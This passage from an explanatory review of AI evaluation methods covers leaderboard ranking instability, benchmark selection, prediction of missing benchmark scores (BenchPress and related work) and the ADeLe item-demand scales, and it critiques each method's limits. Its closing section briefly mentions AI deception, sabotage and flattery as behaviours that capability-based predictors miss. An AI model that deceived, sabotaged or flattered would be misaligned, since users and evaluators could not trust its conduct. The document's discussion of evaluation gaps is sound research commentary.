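Two further experiments in the paper don't depend on the faulty numbers. The first selects benchmarks one at a time, always adding the one that most increases the share of score variance the selected set can reproduce. Seven of the 12 benchmarks were enough to reproduce 90% of the variance. Across 500 resampled sets of models, the procedure chose MuSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU at least 97% of the time.

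The paper calls this share coverage, but it measures only variation in the existing scores, so even 100% coverage would give no information about untested kinds of input. The ranking from the seven selected benchmarks agreed with the full ranking about as well as one from seven random benchmarks (0.77 against 0.79 on Kendall's scale, where 1 is perfect agreement). With only two benchmarks, the selected pair agreed with the full ranking better than a random pair did (0.71 against 0.53).

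The paper also claims that this one-at-a-time selection always achieves at least 63% of the best possible share. Its proof wrongly assumes that a benchmark never adds more when others are in the set. Suppose the variation to reproduce points east. A benchmark pointing north captures none of it, and one pointing north-east captures half. Once the north-east benchmark is in the set, adding the north one captures the other half. The guarantee is therefore unproved, though the measured results don't rely on it.

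The second experiment split the 12 benchmarks at random into two halves of six, 500 times, and compared the rankings from each half. The two halves had different top models in 92% of the splits, and on average 2.83 of their top five models differed. This is good evidence that first place depends on which benchmarks a leaderboard includes, but it doesn't show why. The sample contained only the better half of the models, and the top two were just 0.07 standard deviations apart, so noise alone would often change the leader even if all 12 benchmarks measured the same ability.

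The paper also estimates a 38% to 49% chance that the top two models would swap places if hidden abilities were counted, depending on which of six assumptions about those abilities is used. Its appendix reports simulated rates from 0% to 78% under six such assumptions, so the narrow range isn't reliable.

Sha and Zhao ran a milder test on the full Open LLM Leaderboard, keeping all six benchmarks and changing only their weights. The leader changed in 38% of 10,000 random weightings, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that leads under equal weights ranks 441st on MATH. Positions near the top were more stable than first place. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the most redundant benchmark, the leader dropped to fourth, but only one model fell out of the top ten.

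## Predicting results that were never measured

If a few components explain most of the differences between models' scores, a model's known scores should help predict its unmeasured ones. An evaluator could then run five benchmarks and estimate a hundred others, filling blanks in a score matrix. A different approach rates what each item demands and what each model can do, then compares the two. It can make a prediction for a newly written item.

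### Completing a score matrix

BenchPress, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos released in June 2026, predicts the missing scores in the public table described earlier, which covers 188 models and 316 benchmarks and has 7.6% of its cells filled. They first merged near-duplicates, such as one model at two reasoning settings, because the method could otherwise copy scores from one row to the other. They then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight, which left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Without these minimums, the typical error rose slightly, from 4.6 to 4.9 points.

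BenchPress then works in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score $s$ to its logit, $\log\frac{s}{100-s}$. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a gain from 95% to 98% counts for more than twice as much as a gain from 50% to 60%.
2. Standardise each benchmark, so that its filled cells have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit the formula below to the filled cells and use it to predict the blank ones.
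4. Undo steps 2 and 1 to get back to percentages.

The formula for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all filled cells, $\bar{x}_m$ the average for the model and $\bar{x}_b$ the average for the benchmark. Step 2 makes $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{x}_b$ zero, so a benchmark's difficulty returns only in step 4. This leaves the model's offset $\bar{x}_m$ plus a correction that has rank 2 because it has two terms.

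BenchPress finds the $u$ and $v$ values by alternating least squares. It fixes the benchmarks' values and fits each model's two values by ordinary regression on that model's filled cells, then fixes the models' values and fits each benchmark's values the same way. It repeats these steps until the values settle. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of all the squared values discourages large corrections that depend on only a few scores.

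Suppose there is one correction term and there are two mathematics and two coding benchmarks, each with an average logit of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Earlier models tended to do better in one subject than the other, so the fitted $v$ values are $+1$ for mathematics and $-1$ for coding. A new model has results on one benchmark of each kind.

| | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
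| Measured score | 82% | blank | 62% | blank |
| Logit | 1.5 | | 0.5 | |
| Predicted from the offset alone | | 73% | | 73% |
| Predicted with the correction | | 81% | | 63% |

The model's offset is the average of 1.5 and 0.5, which is 1. The measured scores differ from it by $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, so the best value of $u$ without a penalty would be 0.5. With the penalty it is $1/2.1 \approx 0.48$, which gives predicted logits of 1.48 and 0.52. If the model scored 20% on the second coding benchmark because it mishandles a tool that only this benchmark uses, the prediction would still be 63%.

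Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose rank 2 because it gave the smallest error on hidden scores, even when they removed the 17 newest models from the training data. This is good evidence that rank 2 predicts hidden scores well, but weaker evidence that models differ in only two ways, because with about 31 scores per model, estimating a third direction may add more noise than information. They also report that two components explain at least 91% of the variance in parts of the table that have no missing scores, but those parts are small. The part with 13 benchmarks has only six models, which can't differ in more than five directions.

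### How accurate the predictions are

To measure accuracy, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of each model's scores at random and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for predicting each benchmark's average. It was 4.4 in an August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a lower median error of 3.5 when given the names of the models and benchmarks along with scores from similar models. Without the names, its error was 4.7, so its advantage probably came from what it had learned about them in training.

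They also looked for the most useful benchmarks to run first. Scores on five of them (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1) predicted the rest of a model's scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55 points. In a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only older models and five scores from each new one. The median error was 4.83 points, and it fell to 2.57 with ten scores.

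These last figures count the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If all 84 models had scores on all five chosen benchmarks, 16% of the errors would be zeros, and the median of 3.93 would be the 40th percentile of the errors on the unrevealed scores. The effect is larger for newly released models, which often have few scores. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores, so after ten are revealed, the median of all 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 errors on the unrevealed scores. Its reported error of 0.5 points is therefore the error of its best prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores, had an error of 5.7 points with ten revealed.

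A median also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. BenchPress gives a range for each prediction, and the ranges that contain the true score 90% of the time are about 27 points wide. It can partly identify its more reliable predictions, since the 20% it rated most trustworthy had a median error of 1.83 points.

The predictions correctly ordered 92.1% of model pairs whose true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, compared with 83.8% of all pairs. These are medians across benchmarks. If they held for all pairs pooled together, the predictions would correctly order only about 56% of pairs closer than five points, which are the pairs people most often consult a leaderboard to compare.

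*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) provides an outside check on an earlier version of the table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. Smola chose benchmarks using one group of models and tested the predictions on another. Predictions from ten random benchmarks had an $R^2$ of 0.21, where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained and 0 is no better than predicting the average. No selection method did significantly better than random choice. On a complete table of 5,452 models and 57 MMLU subjects, predictions from five random subjects reached 0.89.

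Smola attributes the difference to the small number of models that share scores in the earlier table, which makes the correlations between benchmarks unreliable. One selection method had an $R^2$ of 0.76 by its own estimate but an actual $R^2$ of −0.09. Smola used a simpler predictor than BenchPress, and $R^2$ penalises large errors that have little effect on a median, so the result doesn't contradict the median error of 4.6 points. But it casts doubt on the claim that choosing the right five benchmarks matters a lot, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose their benchmarks and measured the error on the same table. They recommend repeating the choice for any new table.

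### Cells that are blank for a reason

Classical methods for filling in a table assume that it has low rank and that its blanks fall at random, as Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*. Smola considers the second assumption unlikely for benchmark scores, because the benchmarks a model is run on depend on its age, provider and popularity. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that their table violates this assumption.

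Differences in model age distort predictions because a model's offset reflects only how it compares with models tested on the same benchmarks. Suppose an old model scores 60% on an old benchmark where the average is 50%, and a new model scores 60% on a harder benchmark where only strong models have been tested and the average is also 60%. The old model gets a positive offset and the new one gets zero, even if the new model is much stronger. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks can help the correction terms fix this error, but public tables include few such models.

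Selective publication is harder to detect. Suppose ten developers each run a safety benchmark on one model. Five models score 90%, and their developers publish the results. The other five score 50%, and their developers keep the results private. A completion method is fitted only to the published scores, so it will tend to predict close to 90% for the unpublished ones, about 40 points too high. Hiding some of the published scores and having the method predict them would reveal almost no error, because those scores are also 90%.

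The 4.6 points describe scores that someone chose to publish, but an evaluator wants to predict the unpublished ones. A direct test would be to pick blank cells at random, run those benchmarks and compare the results with the predictions. After 100 runs, the 40th and 60th smallest errors would give roughly a 95% interval for the median error on blank cells. This is practical for benchmarks that are inexpensive to run, and it would measure the effect of both age and selective publication.

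Saha and colleagues tried to relax the assumption that blanks occur at random. They trained a neural network on more than a million artificial tables, including some in which a value's size affects whether it is missing. On language-model scores, the network explained more variance than a standard method for two sparse tables, one of them from BenchPress, but less for two denser ones.

### A record of existing results

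Predicting missing results also requires knowing which results exist. Every Eval Ever is a community repository that collects evaluation results in a common format, including answers to individual items. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that the repository's item-level results covered 165 models and 36 benchmarks but only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Of the pairs of models, 59% had no benchmark in common.

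BenchPress used a larger table, with 653 models and 498 benchmarks, that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built from the repository. Its median error was 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for predicting each benchmark's median.

Helm and colleagues use the answers themselves, because averages discard a lot of information. They measure how alike two models are by comparing their answers to similar questions, so the models don't need to have answered the same ones. If model $i$ gave answer $r_i(q)$ to question $q$, the affinity between models $i$ and $j$ is

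$$A_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{q \in Q_i}\sum_{q' \in Q_j} k_Q(q,q')\, k_R\big(r_i(q), r_j(q')\big)}{\sum_{q \in Q_i}\sum_{q' \in Q_j} k_Q(q,q')},$$

where $Q_i$ is the set of questions that model $i$ answered, $k_Q$ measures how similar two questions are and $k_R$ how similar two answers are. From these affinities the method places all the models on a low-dimensional map, then predicts a model's score from the scores of models near it.

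On a subset of the repository with 45 models and 16 tasks, the method's average error was 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.096 for low-rank completion. On 93 models from HELM, the two methods were nearly equal (0.104 and 0.105). The researchers ran these tests on complete tables from which they had removed results at random, so the tests don't cover results that are missing for a reason.

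### Predictable scores and useful benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that predictable scores do not make a benchmark unnecessary. Running it can still reveal where a model fails and whether the model saw the test data during training. A measured score far above the low-rank prediction is a reason to look for leaked items.

Benchmarks also influence what developers work on. If everyone ran the same five benchmarks, developers could train for those, and the correlations that made the other scores predictable might disappear. Smola raises the same concern and suggests periodic full evaluations.

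Predictions from other benchmarks are also likely to be worst for benchmarks that measure something unusual. Most benchmarks in the BenchPress table have very similar results to at least one other, and the median correlation with the closest match is 0.97. The lowest is 0.62, between a safety suite and its closest match, the coding benchmark HumanEval. The median is inflated because some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. If a benchmark shared five models with each of 100 unrelated benchmarks, there would be a 46% chance that at least one correlated with it at 0.97 or more.

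The predictions seem to depend mainly on models' general strength. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every other benchmark in the same category as the one being predicted, such as all other mathematics tests, the error did not change detectably. Smola found that benchmarks chosen without considering a type of task predicted results on that type no better than randomly chosen benchmarks did.

### Rating what items demand

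A score on a whole benchmark gives the same prediction for its easiest and hardest items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* cites the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest. That number doesn't help predict whether the model will solve a particular problem. The paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, describes a method, ADeLe, that makes a separate prediction for each item.

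The 18 demand scales come in three groups. Eleven describe cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe. Five describe areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, describe features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how much an item differs from common material, which a model may have memorised. Volume is the amount of work in one item. A model that gets a simple addition right 95% of the time gets ten of them all right only about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess, which separates multiple-choice questions from open ones.

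Each scale has a rubric with three example items per level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. For example, a story in which Sally looks for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A new AI model answers the rated items once, and its success at each level of demand determines its 18 abilities. In the paper's illustration with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model is predicted to fail because the item's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's ability is only 2. For actual predictions, the researchers train a small statistical model on each AI model's own results to predict success from the demand ratings.

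Unlike IRT difficulties and effective dimension, these ratings don't depend on which models are in the data. They can also reveal flaws in a benchmark. The paper found that many benchmarks had too few items at some levels of the ability they were meant to test, or also required other abilities.

### What ADeLe predicts well

The researchers tested ADeLe with 15 language models on items from familiar tasks, from tasks left out of the training data, and from benchmarks left out entirely. They compared it with two predictors that work directly from an item's text, one using embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) and the other a fine-tuned language model. ADeLe's predictions were better, especially on the new tasks and benchmarks. This supports the central idea that demand ratings should carry over to new material better than wording does.

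The new benchmarks in this test came from the same collection of common AI benchmarks as the familiar ones. Real inputs, such as a customer's half-finished email, may differ from benchmark items in ways that the ratings miss. The models tested are also far weaker than current ones, with OpenAI's o1 among the most capable.

The paper attributes an important share of the predictability to atypicality, volume and ease of guessing, which have little to do with what a model can do. These factors can help an evaluator predict whether a model will pass an item, but a prediction that depends on the number of answer options doesn't show much about the model's reasoning.

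The researchers also say that their method avoids saturation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. This is true of the scales, since a harder item can receive a higher level without changing the existing ratings. But the ratings group everything above level 4 together, so the items can't determine the ability of a model that passes nearly all those in the top group. Avoiding saturation in practice requires writing harder items, as METR had to do with its longest tasks.

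### Automated ratings and the choice of scales

Using a language model to produce the ratings makes the method affordable but adds a source of error. The paper validated the rubrics by checking that GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's. Its supplement tries DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B as raters and examines the effect of perturbing the ratings. These checks can expose errors that are random or peculiar to one rater, but they are less likely to expose an error that every rater shares, such as underestimating how hard Swahili slang is. If the models under test have the same weakness, ADeLe will predict success on items they fail.

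The researchers adapted the scales from work on human psychology, animal cognition and AI, and chose them to be understandable to people. The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* acknowledges that every such taxonomy carries assumptions from the culture that produced it. It also compares the 18 scales with a single scale of general difficulty, a list of six kinds of generative task and Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals. These comparisons can show that one set of scales predicts better than another, but not that the best set is complete.

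Omitting a demand has the same effect as omitting a factor. The assistant described earlier succeeds 95% of the time, except where five factors combine badly. If a long Swahili prompt with a spreadsheet gets the same ratings as an English prompt that the assistant handles well, ADeLe will predict the same chance of success for both. Adding more rated items won't help unless some of them come from the weak region and a rating distinguishes them from the rest.

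### New models, new benchmarks and new failures

For a new model, completing the score matrix takes less new testing than ADeLe, because the developer has usually published enough scores already. Its accuracy depends on having similar models in the table. In the BenchPress data, errors for individual models vary about 40-fold, and they rise when the table contains only much older models. Smola also found that accuracy usually falls for model families missing from the training data. ADeLe requires running the new model on thousands of items, or on a smaller set that leaves out mostly redundant ones, but its predictions don't depend on how similar the new model is to others.

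ADeLe has a clear advantage on a new benchmark because it can rate the items and predict every profiled model's results before anyone runs them. A completion method needs scores from some models first to estimate the new column's average, spread and $v$ values, and its predictions are still rough after the first scores arrive. With five known scores on a benchmark, the BenchPress ranges that contain the true score 80% of the time were about 32 points wide, and with 20 scores they were still 23 points wide.

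Neither method helps much in predicting a new kind of failure. A score matrix has no column for a behaviour that no benchmark tests, and a model that behaves unlike all earlier ones violates the assumption behind the low-rank fit. ADeLe predicts failure when a demand exceeds an ability, but deception, sabotage and flattery are not failures of ability. An item designed to elicit a lie may rate low on all 18 demand scales, so ADeLe would predict success.

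The supplement describes adding safety demands as a promising direction for future work. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by a secondary author of the paper, also expresses the hope of extending the scales to propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. That would require rubrics for the pressures and opportunities that bring out a behaviour, so somebody would have to recognise the behaviour before the method could predict it.
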